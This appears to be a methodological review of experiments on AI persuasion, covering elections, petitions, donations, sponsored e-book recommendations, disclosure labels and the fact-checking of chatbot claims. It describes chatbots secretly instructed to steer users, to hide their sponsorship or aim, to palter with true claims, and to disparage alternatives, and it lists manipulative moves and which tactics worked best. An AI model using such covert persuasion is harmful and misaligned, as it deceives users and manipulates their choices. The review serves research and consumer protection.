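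Effects on turnout were less consistent. In the US, an AI arguing for a person's own candidate raised their stated likelihood of voting by about two points compared with an AI arguing for the opponent. In Canada there was no clear effect for either side, and in Poland only Trzaskowski's supporters showed an effect, of 4.4 points.

These are all intentions stated minutes after a conversation. People overstate how likely they are to vote, and between the survey and polling day they hear from friends, opponents and the news. A referee pointed out that Lin and colleagues had no measure of real behaviour such as turnout. American researchers can often check public records to see who voted, but no study can check whom they voted for because the ballot is secret.

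### The accuracy of the chatbots' claims

None of these outcomes shows whether true claims persuaded people, so Lin and colleagues had an AI model from the search company Perplexity score each chatbot message from 0 (completely inaccurate) to 100 (completely accurate). The pro-Trump AI's messages scored about 22 points lower than the pro-Harris AI's. Messages supporting the right-leaning candidates also scored lower in Canada (by 4.7 points) and Poland (by 6.3 points). The researchers then had 12 other models write opening replies to 400 of the American participants, and the pro-Trump replies scored lower for every model.

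Two checks provide reasonable evidence that the scoring was sound. On 207 news articles, a Perplexity model's ratings correlated at 0.79 with the average of three professional fact-checkers, whose ratings correlated at only 0.62 with each other. A panel of 407 Democrats and 394 Republicans, on average, agreed with the scores for all 80 chatbot statements tested. But the first check used news articles rather than chatbot messages, and a different Perplexity model from the one that scored the US conversations.

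The scores also mix inaccuracy with one-sidedness. One pro-Harris paragraph praising her transparency received 0 out of 100, and the explanation given was that it was too subjective and biased to assess easily for accuracy. A low score is therefore a reason to read the message, but it does not prove that the message contains a falsehood.

### Signing a real petition

Moving a slider on a survey takes little effort, so to find out whether AI can get people to do something, researchers need an action they can observe. In a shopping experiment, that can be the product a person selects, as in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026). In politics, the best evidence comes from *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (2026), later published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues collected 17,950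 responses from 14,779 British adults in two preregistered experiments.

The researchers assigned each person to one of eight real petitions, on subjects such as nuclear weapons, facial recognition and the treatment of pigs. Participants then talked for about seven minutes with an AI secretly instructed to get them to sign, or with one that discussed a neutral subject such as recycling. Afterwards, the researchers asked them in a survey whether they wanted to sign. Those who said yes could go to a separate website, enter their first and last name and email address, agree to receive emails from the organisation behind the petition, and click a button to sign. The researchers counted people as signing only if they completed every step.

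The persuasive AI raised petition signing by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment, in September 2025, and by 19.7 points in the second, in March 2026. The second experiment used newer models, some new petitions and eight persuasion strategies drawn from psychology, so the larger effect has several possible causes. The new strategies are unlikely to be the whole explanation, because an instruction to give information about the issue appeared in both experiments and its effect rose from about 12 points to 16.2.

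The effects on money were smaller:

| Outcome | Effect of the persuasive AI |
|---|---|
| Donation from a study bonus of £0.50 to £4 | +£0.08, or 4.9% of the bonus |
| Keeping money raised for the petition's organisation instead of switching it to another charity | +11.3 pp |
| Clicks on a dull task that raised money for the organisation | +2.3 clicks, out of a maximum of 100 |
| Giving a 25p charity allocation to the organisation | +6.1 pp |

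The clicking result is fragile, because it is no longer statistically significant without the petition on child poverty.

An average donation also combines how many people give with how much they give. In the November revision of the Save the Children experiment, people who talked to Claude gave 21.3 pence more than the neutral group, and those who talked to a canvasser gave 6.6 pence more. Compared with the canvassers, Claude raised the share of people who gave anything by 6.0 percentage points and the average gift among donors by 12.9 pence. The figure for donors is harder to interpret because the persuader influences who becomes a donor, so Claude's donors and the canvassers' donors may have differed from the start.

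Signing a petition takes only a minute, and someone who signs one about pig farming hasn't necessarily changed what they eat. Hackenburg and colleagues did not store the names and email addresses, so their count would also include anyone who filled in the form with invented details. They say the results may not extend to higher-stakes behaviour such as vaccination.

### Whether attitudes predict actions

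Most persuasion studies measure only attitudes, but the chatbot that changes the most minds may not be the one that gets the most people to act. Hackenburg and colleagues compared effects on attitudes with effects on behaviour in two experiments. The correlation was 0.05 across the 15 conditions of the first experiment (five models, each with three types of instruction) and 0.18 across the eight strategies in the second. They describe the two effects as uncorrelated.

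That wording is too strong for 15 data points. The usual way to get a range for a correlation r across n conditions is to convert it to a new scale, add and subtract a margin, and convert the ends back:

z = ½ × ln((1 + r) ÷ (1 − r)), with a margin of 1.96 ÷ √(n − 3)

For r = 0.05 and n = 15, z is 0.05 and the margin is 0.57. Converted back, the range runs from about −0.47 to +0.55. The ranges are approximate, because all the conditions share one control group:

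| Correlation across conditions | Estimate | Conditions | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attitude effect and signing effect, first experiment | 0.05 | 15 | −0.47 to +0.55 |
| Attitude effect and signing effect, second experiment | 0.18 | 8 | −0.60 to +0.79 |
| Self-reported learning and attitude effect, first experiment | 0.87 | 15 | +0.65 to +0.96 |
| Self-reported learning and signing effect, first experiment | −0.15 | 15 | −0.62 to +0.39 |

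The data are consistent with a moderately strong link between attitudes and signing, whether positive or negative. The 0.87 shows that 15 conditions are enough to detect a very close relationship. In conditions where participants said they had learned more, attitudes changed more, but the same was not true of signing. The ranges for learning's links with attitudes and with signing don't overlap, so this contrast is much better established than the absence of a link between attitudes and actions. It doesn't prove that learning changed people's minds, because people who have been persuaded may be more willing to say they learned something.

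Noise could also make a link harder to detect. Each of the 15 conditions had only about 430 people, so the typical chance error in its signing rate could be as large as 2.4 percentage points. If half of the variation in signing rates between conditions were noise, a true correlation of 0.7 would show up as about 0.5 on average.

Each data point in the correlation is a whole condition, not a person, so the result does not rule out that people who changed their minds were more likely to sign. On average, the AI increased both support and signing.

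Comparing randomly assigned instructions gives better evidence of a gap between changing attitudes and changing actions. In the first experiment, telling the AI to give information about the issue raised support for the petition by 0.20 SD, compared with 0.07 SD for other instructions, but had about the same effect on signing. In the second, the information strategy was among the best at changing attitudes but the worst at producing signatures. It increased signing by 16.2 points, compared with about 20 for the others. Letting the AI choose freely among all the techniques increased signing most, by 23.7 points, followed by helping people make a concrete plan for when and how to act, at 21.2. Hackenburg and colleagues explored this comparison in the first experiment and preregistered it for the second.

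The effects on attitudes were also concentrated among people who did not already support the petition, while the effects on actions were concentrated among people who did. This analysis was exploratory, but the pattern makes sense. Supporters have little left to be persuaded of and may only need a push to act, while opponents can soften a good deal without wanting to sign anything. The researchers checked whether supporters' attitudes had hit the top of the scale and concluded that this did not explain the pattern. Lin and colleagues saw something similar in the US, where the AIs mainly changed the preferences of people on the other side and the turnout intentions of people on their own side.

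A study that measures only attitudes can show that a chatbot changes minds, but it is a poor guide to which chatbot or instruction will produce the most petition signatures. It can also miss the influence of a chatbot that gets people who already agree to act.

### Weeks and months later

An effect measured straight after a conversation may be gone by polling day. To check whether it lasts, researchers can ask the same people again after a delay that suits the decision, such as weeks for an election campaign. No delay is needed for a purchase made during the chat.

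| Study | Delay | Effect at first | Effect at recontact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Velez and colleagues, attitudes to social media | 3 weeks | 0.168 SD | 0.101 SD |
| Lin and colleagues, US candidates | Over a month | 2.9 points | About a quarter of the original, not distinguishable from zero |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, AI on British policies | 5 to 10 months | 12.9 points | 1.9 points |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, humans on British policies | 5 to 10 months | 7.3 points | 0.4 points, not distinguishable from zero |

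The social media result comes from a side experiment in the basic income study. The researchers paid people to discuss social media with a chatbot that secretly favoured it.

Lin and colleagues give a more optimistic account of their own result, that slightly more than a third of the effect survived. They reached it with a regression, a formula fitted to the data:

Change by recontact = a + b × immediate change + c × starting rating

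They found that b was 0.34 and interpreted it as the share of the effect that lasted. But b can be well above zero even if a chatbot persuades nobody. Suppose each rating is a person's stable view plus random error. Regression to the mean then affects both changes, because they share a starting rating, and controlling for that rating only partly corrects for this. In that case, b equals R ÷ (1 + R), where R is the reliability of a rating. If R is 0.9, b would be 0.47 without any persuasion.

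The researchers defend the method with simulations in which it detected lasting effects far more often than a direct comparison of the groups, but those simulations assumed that the first two ratings contained no slips. Random assignment protects only the direct comparison, which found about 26% of the original effect, with too much uncertainty to rule out zero. Lin and colleagues are right that the follow-up was too small to detect an effect of that size reliably, but the way to fix that is to run a larger one.

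The British follow-up is longer and gives clearer evidence. When 2,782 people rated the policies again for Hackenburg and colleagues, about 14% of AI's original effect remained. AI's lead over the human persuaders had fallen from several points to 1.5.

People who return for a follow-up may differ from those who don't. In the US experiment, 16% of participants did not return, and Lin and colleagues checked their result by assuming that any effect on them had vanished. Hackenburg and colleagues found that return rates were similar for AI and human conversations, and that AI's lead remained after several corrections for participants who did not return.

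An action can still have effects after the persuasion behind it has faded. The Save the Children conversations had no detectable effect on later giving, but the charity kept the original donations. Similarly, a signature stays on a petition after the signer has lost interest.

### Demand effects

After hearing for nine minutes that a tax is a good idea, people who are asked about the tax can guess which answer the researchers hope for. If they adjust their answers to oblige, this is called a demand effect. Subtracting the results of a control group that chatted about gardening doesn't remove it, because that group had no hint about which answer to give.

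Demand effects may differ between groups in a study. Velez and colleagues asked participants whether the chatbot had been trying to persuade them. Ratings were 1.55 SD higher after the open conversation than after a neutral one, but only 0.13 SD higher with the covert chatbot than with the ordinary one. People in the open conversation also answered the same three questions immediately before and after it. Any urge to please would therefore have inflated the open conversation's effect much more than the covert chatbot's, so part of the tenfold difference between them could be a demand effect, though nobody knows how much.

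Researchers can try to hide a study's purpose from participants. In the US election experiment, Lin and colleagues told participants that the study was about how humans and AI interact and that the AI was neutral, then revealed the truth afterwards. However, Nature Asia (2025), in a press summary of the paper, describes participants as aware that the AI would try to persuade them. This discrepancy affects how to interpret the result, because people who know the aim may play along or become more guarded, while people who believe an AI is neutral may trust it more than they would trust a campaign's chatbot.

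Another check is to tell a random group of participants which result the researchers expect. If their answers hardly differ from those of the other participants, the wish to please the researchers probably doesn't account for much of the effect.

Recontacting participants later also helps distinguish real persuasion from demand effects, in which people tell researchers what they think the researchers want to hear. Hackenburg and colleagues argue that demand effects are a poor explanation for changes that last for months. That is a good argument about the 1.9 points that lasted, but the other 11 could have been real persuasion that wore off, demand effects, or some of each.

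The strongest check against participants acting only to please the researchers is to measure actions that require them to give something up. Handing over a real name and email address and accepting a charity's emails asks more of participants than moving a slider. The donation outcomes in the petition study's two experiments also differ in this respect. In the first experiment, participants gave away part of their own bonus. In the second, they decided where 25p of charity money should go and could not keep it, so favouring the petition's organisation cost them nothing. The eight-pence result from the first experiment is therefore better evidence of persuasion.

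## Measuring whether a shopping assistant steers purchases

Researchers can't tell from purchase records alone why a shopper bought something. If 40% of a shop's customers buy the toaster that its chatbot recommends, the chatbot may have persuaded them, or the toaster may simply be the best one. Comparing promoted products with the rest on a real website doesn't isolate the effect of promotion either, because sellers choose what to promote and may favour products that already sell well.

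### Sponsoring products at random

The solution is to let a computer choose at random which products the assistant promotes. Suppose the assistant shows each shopper five toasters and the computer picks one of them to be "sponsored". Across many shoppers, the sponsored toasters are no better, cheaper or more famous on average than the others. If promotion has no effect, shoppers will choose the sponsored toaster 20% of the time, and any excess too large to be chance must come from the promotion:

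Effect of promotion = share of shoppers who chose a sponsored product − share of displayed products that were sponsored

If 35% of shoppers choose the sponsored toaster, compared with a baseline of 20%, the effect is 15 percentage points. To compare ways of promoting products, researchers also need to assign shoppers at random to the different assistants.

Francesco Salvi, Alejandro Cuevas and Manoel Horta Ribeiro used this design in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, which reports two preregistered experiments from early 2026. They asked 2,012 US residents who regularly read e-books to choose a book from a catalogue of 5,495 with an average price of $7.40. Participants expected to receive the book free. Some used a search page, and the rest talked to a chatbot running on one of five models.

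Each time someone asked the chatbot for suggestions, the software found the five books that best matched the request and marked one of them at random as sponsored. The search page listed ten books at a time and marked two. Neither system repeated a book in later results, so no book could be sponsored in one list and unsponsored in the next.

The researchers tested five ways of promoting the sponsored books:

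- **Search:** the search page put sponsored books at the top, without a label.
- **Neutral chat:** the chatbot showed the sponsored book first but described every book in the catalogue's own words.
- **Persuasive chat:** the chatbot had instructions to push people strongly towards the sponsored book and never to disclose this.
- **Labelled chat:** the chatbot was just as persuasive, but the researchers warned participants about the promotion and put a "Sponsored" label on the book.
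- **Subtle chat:** the chatbot had instructions to persuade people without arousing suspicion.

| Version | Chose a sponsored book | Kept the book instead of taking $1 | Correct detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search | 22.4% | 33.1% | 2.9% |
| Neutral chat | 26.8% | 30.3% | 3.6% |
| Persuasive chat | 61.2% | 37.6% | 17.9% |
| Labelled chat | 55.5% | 38.7% | 35.1% |
| Subtle chat | 40.7% | 38.2% | 9.5% |

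One book in five was sponsored, so the persuasive chat's effect was 61.2 − 20 = 41.2 percentage points. The subtle chat's effect was 20.7 points, and the search page's was 2.4 points, which could be due to chance.

Salvi and colleagues correctly say that AI persuasion nearly tripled the rate at which people chose sponsored products compared with search. But this compares a persuasive chatbot with a search page that contained no persuasion. Moving from the search page to the neutral chat raised the rate by 4.4 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from about −1.5 to +10.3. Telling the chatbot to persuade raised it by another 34.4 points.

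The persuasive chatbot also wrote its own descriptions, while the neutral one used the catalogue's. Livelier writing alone probably doesn't explain the result, because livelier descriptions of all five books would not favour the one the computer had picked.

### Keeping the book

After choosing a book, participants could keep it or take a $1 bonus. Roughly two-thirds took the bonus. In a pilot that offered $2, almost everyone did.

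Salvi and colleagues argue that the chatbot created real conviction, because people in the persuasive chat kept their books about as often as people in the other groups. The data are compatible with that, but also with a sizeable difference. The keep rate was 4.6 percentage points higher in the persuasive chat than on the search page, with an interval of −4.7 to +13.8 after correction for multiple comparisons. Most people in every group preferred a dollar to a book that sold for about seven dollars, so they did not want their book very much.

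The keep rate also includes people who chose an unsponsored book. A company that sells sponsored placements would care more about the share of people who chose and kept a sponsored book. If people kept sponsored and unsponsored books at the same rate, that share would be about 23% in the persuasive chat (0.612 × 0.376) and 7% with the search page.

The researchers then told participants about the promotion, identified the sponsored books and offered the same choice again:

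| Version | Kept the book at first | Then switched to cash | Then switched to the book | Net change (pp) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search | 133 of 402 | 10 | 5 | −1.2 |
| Neutral chat | 122 of 403 | 14 | 1 | −3.2 |
| Persuasive chat | 152 of 404 | 26 | 5 | −5.2 |
| Labelled chat | 155 of 400 | 23 | 3 | −5.0 |
| Subtle chat | 154 of 403 | 24 | 3 | −5.2 |

Most participants had already taken the dollar and had no book to give up, which helps explain why the net change was only five points. Among people in the persuasive chat who had kept their book, about one in six gave it up after learning what the chatbot had been doing. The rate with the search page was one in thirteen. Regret may have been even more common among people the chatbot had steered, because some who kept a book had chosen an unsponsored one and had less reason to reconsider.

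The figures may also be too high. Asking people to choose again immediately after revealing a manipulation hints that they should change their minds, so some of the switching may be a demand effect.

### Noticing the promotion

To measure detection, Salvi and colleagues asked participants whether they had noticed any bias in the recommendations. Those who said yes picked out the books the assistant had seemed to favour. Their score was the share of those books that were sponsored, and people who had noticed no bias scored zero.

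In the persuasive chat, 22.3% of participants said they had noticed bias, and on average 80.1% of the books they identified as promoted were in fact sponsored. Multiplying the two gives the 17.9% in the table. Some people report bias whatever they are shown, so the rate needs a baseline. With the search page, 11.7% reported bias, and they identified sponsored books little better than by guessing. In the subtle chat, 14.6% reported bias, which is statistically indistinguishable from the search page's rate.

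These figures probably understate what people noticed, because the question asked about "bias". In the labelled chat, the researchers had warned everyone about the promotion and marked the sponsored books on the screen, yet only 39.9% reported bias. Some of the others may have missed the labels, but some may have seen them and considered them ordinary advertising, which is close to the researchers' own explanation. It would have been clearer to ask whether the assistant had been promoting particular books, and to pay people for correct answers.

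In *Experimental Evidence That Conversational Artificial Intelligence Can Steer Consumer Behavior Without Detection* (2024), Werner, Soraperra and colleagues had 528 people in the UK ask GPT-4 about two Haruki Murakami novels, *Norwegian Wood* and *Kafka on the Shore*, and then say which they would buy. The researchers told the chatbot not to lie, but secretly instructed it to favour one of the novels, chosen at random for each participant.

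When asked whether the chatbot had been trying to influence their choice, 61% said yes, and 96% of those named the right book. Several differences could explain why the 61% is so much higher than the 22.3% in the e-book experiment. There were only two books to compare, correct answers earned a £2 bonus, and the researchers had told participants that the chatbot served a seller who preferred to sell some books over others. The 61% may also include lucky guesses, since the chatbot steered everyone and "yes" was always correct. The experiment had no unsteered group to show how many people would have said yes anyway.

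Werner and colleagues estimate that 36% of participants would have chosen the other book if the chatbot had favoured it. The effect was still clear among participants who noticed the steering. As in the election experiments, the 36 points are the difference between steering people in two opposite directions, so they are not comparable with the 41 points in the e-book study.

### Playing down the alternatives

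The persuasive chatbot in the e-book experiment promoted sponsored books mostly without lying. Salvi and colleagues had three AI models check every book description for eleven techniques, and counted a technique only when all three models found it. The chatbot used superlatives and emotional language 96 percentage points more often for sponsored books than for the others, but demonstrably false praise only 3 points more often.

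The chatbot also presented unsponsored books less favorably. It attached caveats or warnings to them 55 percentage points more often than to sponsored books, and gave them flat, minimal descriptions 42 percentage points more often. Its descriptions of sponsored books were on average 67 words longer.

The researchers then looked at which techniques predicted that a person would choose a sponsored book. Each figure below is the predicted increase when the chatbot goes from treating all the books alike to using the technique as one-sidedly as possible:

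| Technique | Predicted increase (pp) | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Caveats and warnings about the other books | 20.9 | 10.9 to 31.0 |
| Flat descriptions of the other books | 18.9 | 7.7 to 30.0 |
| Matching the sponsored book to the person's tastes | 11.8 | 3.8 to 19.8 |

Playing down the alternatives predicted people's choices better than any form of praise, but this doesn't show that it was more persuasive. The chatbot used superlatives for nearly every sponsored book, so there were few conversations without them for comparison. The researchers also acknowledge that the chatbot adapted to each conversation, so a person's reactions may have influenced both what it wrote and which book they chose. To find out which technique is more persuasive, the researchers would need to randomly assign chatbots either to only praise the sponsored book or to only play down the others.

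The subtle chatbot was instructed to keep all descriptions about equally long. Compared with the persuasive chat, the sponsored book's length advantage fell from 67 words to 29, and sponsored choices were 20.5 points lower. A shop could easily adopt an equal-length rule, and an outsider could easily check it. But the subtle chatbot was also meant to avoid suspicion, so the experiment can't show how much the rule achieves by itself.

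### Whether "Sponsored" labels fail

Salvi and colleagues conclude that standard transparency measures do "remarkably little" to weaken AI persuasion. Their labels clearly did not eliminate it, since 55.5% of people in the labelled chat still chose a sponsored book, but it is much less certain whether the labels reduced it at all.

The labelled chat's rate was 5.7 points below the persuasive chat's. The standard error, the typical chance error in an estimate, was about 3.5 points, and the 95% confidence interval runs from a drop of 12.6 points to a rise of 1.1. A regulator might think a drop of 12.6 points well worth having, since it would remove more than a third of the 34.4 points that persuasion added to the neutral chat's rate.

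The experiment was too small to be conclusive. The researchers planned for about 400 people per group to detect differences of around 10 points, but after they corrected for making ten comparisons, their chance of detecting a true 10-point drop was only slightly better than even. Even without the correction, they would have needed nearly 1,200 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting a true drop of 5.7 points.

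People used the persuasive chat between 19 and 26 January 2026 and the labelled chat between 9 and 11 February, so the researchers could not randomly assign them to one or the other. Because sponsorship was random, the results still show that promotion worked in both groups. But the label may not have caused the difference between the groups, since the people recruited in February may have differed from those recruited in January.

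The news had also changed, because OpenAI (2026) announced on 9 February that it was starting to test adverts in ChatGPT in the United States. Participants who had just read about adverts in chatbots may have been more suspicious with or without a label. If so, the label's own effect was smaller than 5.7 points. But if the February group was easier to persuade for some other reason, the label's effect was larger.

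The results for individual models are another reason to doubt that labels do nothing. With GPT-5.2, the share of people choosing a sponsored book was 12 points higher in the labelled chat than in the persuasive chat. With the other four models, it was about 10 points lower on average. Each model had only about 80 people in each group, so the pattern may be noise.

A better test would recruit everyone at the same time and separate the parts of the treatment. The labelled chat combined a warning before the task, a label on the book and an instruction to the chatbot to disclose sponsorship whenever it mentioned a sponsored book elsewhere. The chatbot occasionally presented sponsorship as a sign of quality. Researchers could randomly assign people to the warning, the label, both or neither, while keeping the chatbot's instructions the same.

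Experiments outside shopping also suggest that disclosure often has little effect. In *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making* (Greubel, Guhling and Herweg, 2026), a chatbot influenced people's choice between two investment funds just as much when they knew that the bank providing it had an interest in their choice. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) reports a preregistered experiment with 2,610 people on chatbots that tend to agree with the user. Warnings about this tendency lowered trust by up to 0.18 SD but had little effect on how far people followed the chatbots' advice.

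More specific disclosure may work better than a "Sponsored" label. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) describes an interface that exposes a chatbot's manipulative tactics to the user. The interface reduced the change in people's beliefs and cut their rating of the chatbot's good intentions from 5.02 to 3.51. A "Sponsored" label identifies the product someone paid to promote, but it doesn't reveal that the chatbot has been underselling the other four. That could explain the difference, although only an experiment comparing both kinds of disclosure on the same task could confirm it.

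### Adverts inside chatbot answers

For *GenAI Advertising*, Tang, Sun and colleagues (2024) built a chatbot that worked product mentions into its answers to ordinary questions. The system identified the topic of the conversation, picked one of ten relevant products or brands at random and promoted it until the topic changed. The researchers assigned each of 179 people to a version with no adverts, unlabelled adverts or labelled adverts.

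People rated answers with unlabelled adverts as more credible and helpful than answers without adverts. When the adverts were labelled, people found the chatbot less trustworthy and more intrusive, but 49.15% still noticed no adverts. That percentage matches 29 out of 59 people, so the true share could be from about 36% to 62%. Very few people clicked on the disclosure, and several asked the chatbot about the adverts instead, which suggests that a chatbot's answers to such questions matter as much as the label.

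Tang and colleagues measured opinions of the chatbot, not purchases. But they drew the advertised product at random from ten, so a purchase study would be straightforward. Researchers could later offer people all ten products and check whether they chose the advertised one more than 10% of the time.

Newer work has also focused on opinions. *LLMAdBench* (2026) has people compare answers that contain the same advert in different positions, with and without a disclosure. *Monetizing Intelligence* (2026) cites an experiment by Qin and colleagues in which disclosing an advert reduced trust in the AI by making it seem less neutral, even though the advert was for a product people had asked for. A company that wants to keep its users' trust may therefore have a reason to make disclosures easy to miss.

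Other researchers test models without shoppers. In *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) examined what models do when a sponsor's interests conflict with the user's. According to *Just Ask for a Table* (2026), the researchers gently nudged 23 models to promote a sponsored flight that cost about twice as much as the alternative, and most recommended it. This measures the models' propensity to steer users rather than their effect on purchases, because nobody had to decide whether to pay for the flight.

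*Just Ask for a Table* repeated the test with twelve models and looked for ways users could protect themselves. The most effective short request cut sponsored recommendations by a factor of 47 on average in ten open-source models, and to zero in two OpenAI models. But users who don't suspect a sponsor have little reason to make the request.

### From free e-books to real shops

The e-book experiment is good evidence that a chatbot can steer an inexpensive choice among similar products. The software had already selected five books that matched the person's request, so many participants may have had only a slight preference among them. They weren't paying, so a sponsored book could not cost them more than another. The researchers asked them not to look the books up online. People buying a laptop or a pension have more to lose and can check reviews, so they may be harder to steer.

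But a real company would have advantages that the researchers gave up. Because sponsorship was random, the chatbot often had to promote a book that didn't suit the person particularly well, whereas an advertiser could target the people most likely to want its product. A shop could also learn from months of conversations. The experiment can't show which of these differences matters most, and it tested only e-books, in one short session, with regular e-book readers.

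Participants who had chosen to keep their book received its price in cash instead, because the researchers discovered after collecting the data that they could not deliver e-books. Participants believed throughout that they would get the book, so the change could not have affected their choices.

A chatbot can also steer purchases when no seller has paid for promotion. In *The price of advice*, Zac and Gal ran a laboratory experiment on real purchases. According to a summary on ProMarket, the chatbots directed shoppers to established brands at higher prices, without a clear improvement in quality. Randomizing sponsorship would show zero promotion effect for a chatbot that always recommends the most famous brand, because it treats sponsored and unsponsored products alike. To detect this kind of steering, researchers have to compare the prices and quality of what people buy with and without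 the chatbot.

The adverts now in ChatGPT are quite different from the persuasive chat. OpenAI says that they appear below the answer with a clear label, that they run on separate systems from the chat model, and that advertisers cannot alter its responses. Communicate Online's *ChatGPT's first Ads reveal who is seeing them* reports that researchers who collected real ChatGPT adverts also found them clearly separated from the answer. Google is less strict about placement. *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026) notes that Google's adverts can appear above, below and, in some markets, within its AI-written search summaries.

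The 61.2% is therefore an estimate of what a company could achieve by telling its chatbot to sell, not of the effect of today's ChatGPT adverts. Visibly separating an advert from the answer above it also doesn't prove that the answer is independent of the advert. OpenAI could test that by withholding an advertiser's campaign from a random half of the conversations in which it would normally appear, then comparing how often the answers in each half recommend that advertiser.

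## Establishing that the persuasion was deceptive

The chatbot that steered most shoppers to a sponsored e-book rarely lied about the book, but it hid the fact that it was promoting it. A chatbot that openly argues for a new tax and cites an invented statistic has the opposite fault. Neither fault shows up in the size of a treatment effect, so researchers have to examine the conversations and the instructions behind them:

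| What to check | What researchers need | What the check can miss |
|---|---|---|
| False claims | Full transcripts, and sources from the time of the conversation | True statements that mislead |
| One-sided omission | A list, written in advance, of facts that matter to the decision | Facts nobody thought to list |
| Hidden aim or sponsor | The system prompt, any sponsorship contract, and everything the user saw | An aim that came from the model's training |
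| Manipulative moves | Definitions with examples, and raters who apply them consistently | Deception in a calm, factual tone |

Manipulative moves are not always deceptive, since a chatbot can frighten someone with the truth.

### Checking claims for truth

A person can fact-check a few dozen transcripts, but a large experiment produces tens of thousands, so researchers now give most of the checking to AI models. The largest example comes from the British experiments published in *Science* in December 2025. Hackenburg and colleagues tested 19 models and collected 76,977 responses from 42,357 people, many of whom took part more than once.

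GPT-4o listed every checkable claim in the chatbots' messages, 466,769 in total. A version of GPT-4o with web search then rated each claim's accuracy from 0 to 100, gave a short reason and linked to its sources. The average rating was 77, and 81% of the claims were counted as accurate because they scored above 50.

To test this method, two professional fact-checkers rated the claims in 198 messages. The AI's ratings correlated at 0.84 with the average of theirs, which is good evidence that the AI can tell an accurate message from an inaccurate one. It is weaker evidence that the 81% figure is correct. If the AI had rated everything 15 points too low, the correlation would be the same, but many more claims would have fallen below 50. The sample was also spread evenly from very inaccurate to very accurate messages, which makes agreement easier than it would be on ordinary messages, most of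 which were fairly accurate. All 198 messages came from the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, so the test did not cover GPT-4.5, which had some of the worst accuracy scores.

Timing can cause fact-checking errors too. The first conversations took place in December 2024 and fact-checking began the following April, so a claim about the "current" inflation rate could have been true when the chatbot made it and false when the AI fact-checker looked it up.

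Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, added two useful steps. Their chatbots argued for or against conspiracy theories with 3,996 Americans. An AI model then extracted the claims, set aside those too vague to check, and recorded whether each of the others supported or opposed the theory. The second step matters because a chatbot that gets a date wrong in passing has made a false claim but has not used it to persuade anyone. The average conversation contained about 35 claims, of which only 12 or 13 were concrete, checkable and relevant to the theory, so an error rate calculated from all 35 could be very different from one calculated from those 12 or 13.

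The two research teams also used different cutoffs. Costello and colleagues called a claim false if it scored below 40, while Hackenburg's team called it inaccurate at 50 or below. A claim rated 45 would therefore count as inaccurate in Hackenburg's study but not as false in Costello's, so their percentages are not comparable. A new study should report the full spread of ratings and have people check a random sample of claims from every group without knowing which chatbot made them. Otherwise, a rater that is harsher on one side of a political argument could make that side's chatbot look less honest.

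### True claims that mislead

In the conspiracy experiments, people's belief in the theory rose even in the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims. It rose by 10.7 points out of 100 with a version of GPT-4o whose safeguards had been removed, 11.5 with the standard version and 5.1 with a version instructed to be truthful. About nine in ten of the theories were false according to the same fact-checking method, so the chatbots were leading people to false conclusions with mostly accurate evidence.

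Costello and colleagues use the term "paltering" for creating a false impression with true statements. Their figures do not rule out that accuracy makes a difference, because the most accurate conversations may have been about the theories with the most truth in them.

Before reading any transcripts, researchers looking for omissions should list the facts a person would need. For the phone contract with three free months, the list might include the two-year minimum term, the price after the free period and the cancellation fee. Researchers can then count how often each fact appears in the transcripts.

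Researchers also need a comparison, because an ordinary assistant leaves things out too. Suppose the unmodified assistant mentions the contract's minimum term in 70% of conversations and the version with sales instructions mentions it in 10%. If they assigned people to the two versions at random, the instructions caused the difference. To check whether the missing fact matters, they could tell a random half of the customers about it afterwards and see whether more of them change their minds than in the other half.

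The conspiracy experiments included something similar, mainly for ethical reasons. Everyone who had heard a chatbot promote a theory then talked to another chatbot, which rebutted the false claims. In the experiment with the safeguards removed, belief fell by 19.2 points, ending 5.8 points below where it had started. The drop was good for the participants, but it is hard to interpret as a measure of deception because the second chatbot was also trying to persuade them, which a plain list of corrections would have avoided.

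### Hidden aims

In an experiment, the researchers know the chatbot's aim because they wrote the system prompt. They also need a record of everything the participant saw, including the consent form, the introduction, any labels and the chatbot's answers to direct questions about its purpose.

A general warning about accuracy does not disclose an AI system's aim. The consent form in the conspiracy experiments included a warning that information might be inaccurate, but participants who read it still could not tell which claims the chatbot had invented. Such warnings may also make participants more suspicious than ordinary users, which would reduce the measured effect.

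Participants' impressions are a poor test of whether a chatbot had a hidden aim. In Google DeepMind's study of manipulation, Akbulut and colleagues secretly instructed the model to argue for one side of a public policy issue, yet participants rated it between 3.5 and 3.7 out of 5 for balance and objectivity. In the conspiracy experiment with the safeguards removed, people found the chatbot that promoted their theory no more biased than the one that debunked it, and they found it more collaborative and its arguments stronger. Asking people what they noticed, as in the shopping experiments, measures how well an aim was hidden, but only the prompt can establish that the chatbot had one.

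Measuring how much concealment contributed to the persuasion requires another random assignment. All participants talk to a chatbot with the same persuasive instructions, but a randomly chosen half first read a plain statement of what it will argue for and who is paying for it. If that half is persuaded less than the other, concealment was part of what made the chatbot persuasive.

### Counting manipulative moves

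Akbulut and colleagues had an AI judge look for eight moves in the chatbot's replies:

- making the person feel guilty
- exaggerating or inventing dangers
- blaming or maligning a group of outsiders
- casting doubt on the people and institutions around the person, such as the news media
- casting doubt on the person's own memory or judgement
- promising rewards that are unlikely to arrive
- applying pressure to conform
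- creating false urgency or scarcity

They count these moves whether or not anyone changes their mind, because they consider trying to impair someone's reasoning a harm in itself. In its code of practice, the EU asks developers to assess manipulation and focuses more on outcomes.

The judge flagged 30.3% of replies with manipulative instructions and 8.8% with only a hidden goal, but each conversation had at least five exchanges, so the share of conversations with a flagged reply could be higher. If flagged replies were scattered at random, the 8.8% rate would put at least one in about 37% of five-reply conversations (1 − 0.912⁵). They probably cluster in certain conversations, so the real share is likely to be lower than 37%, though it could still be well above 8.8%.

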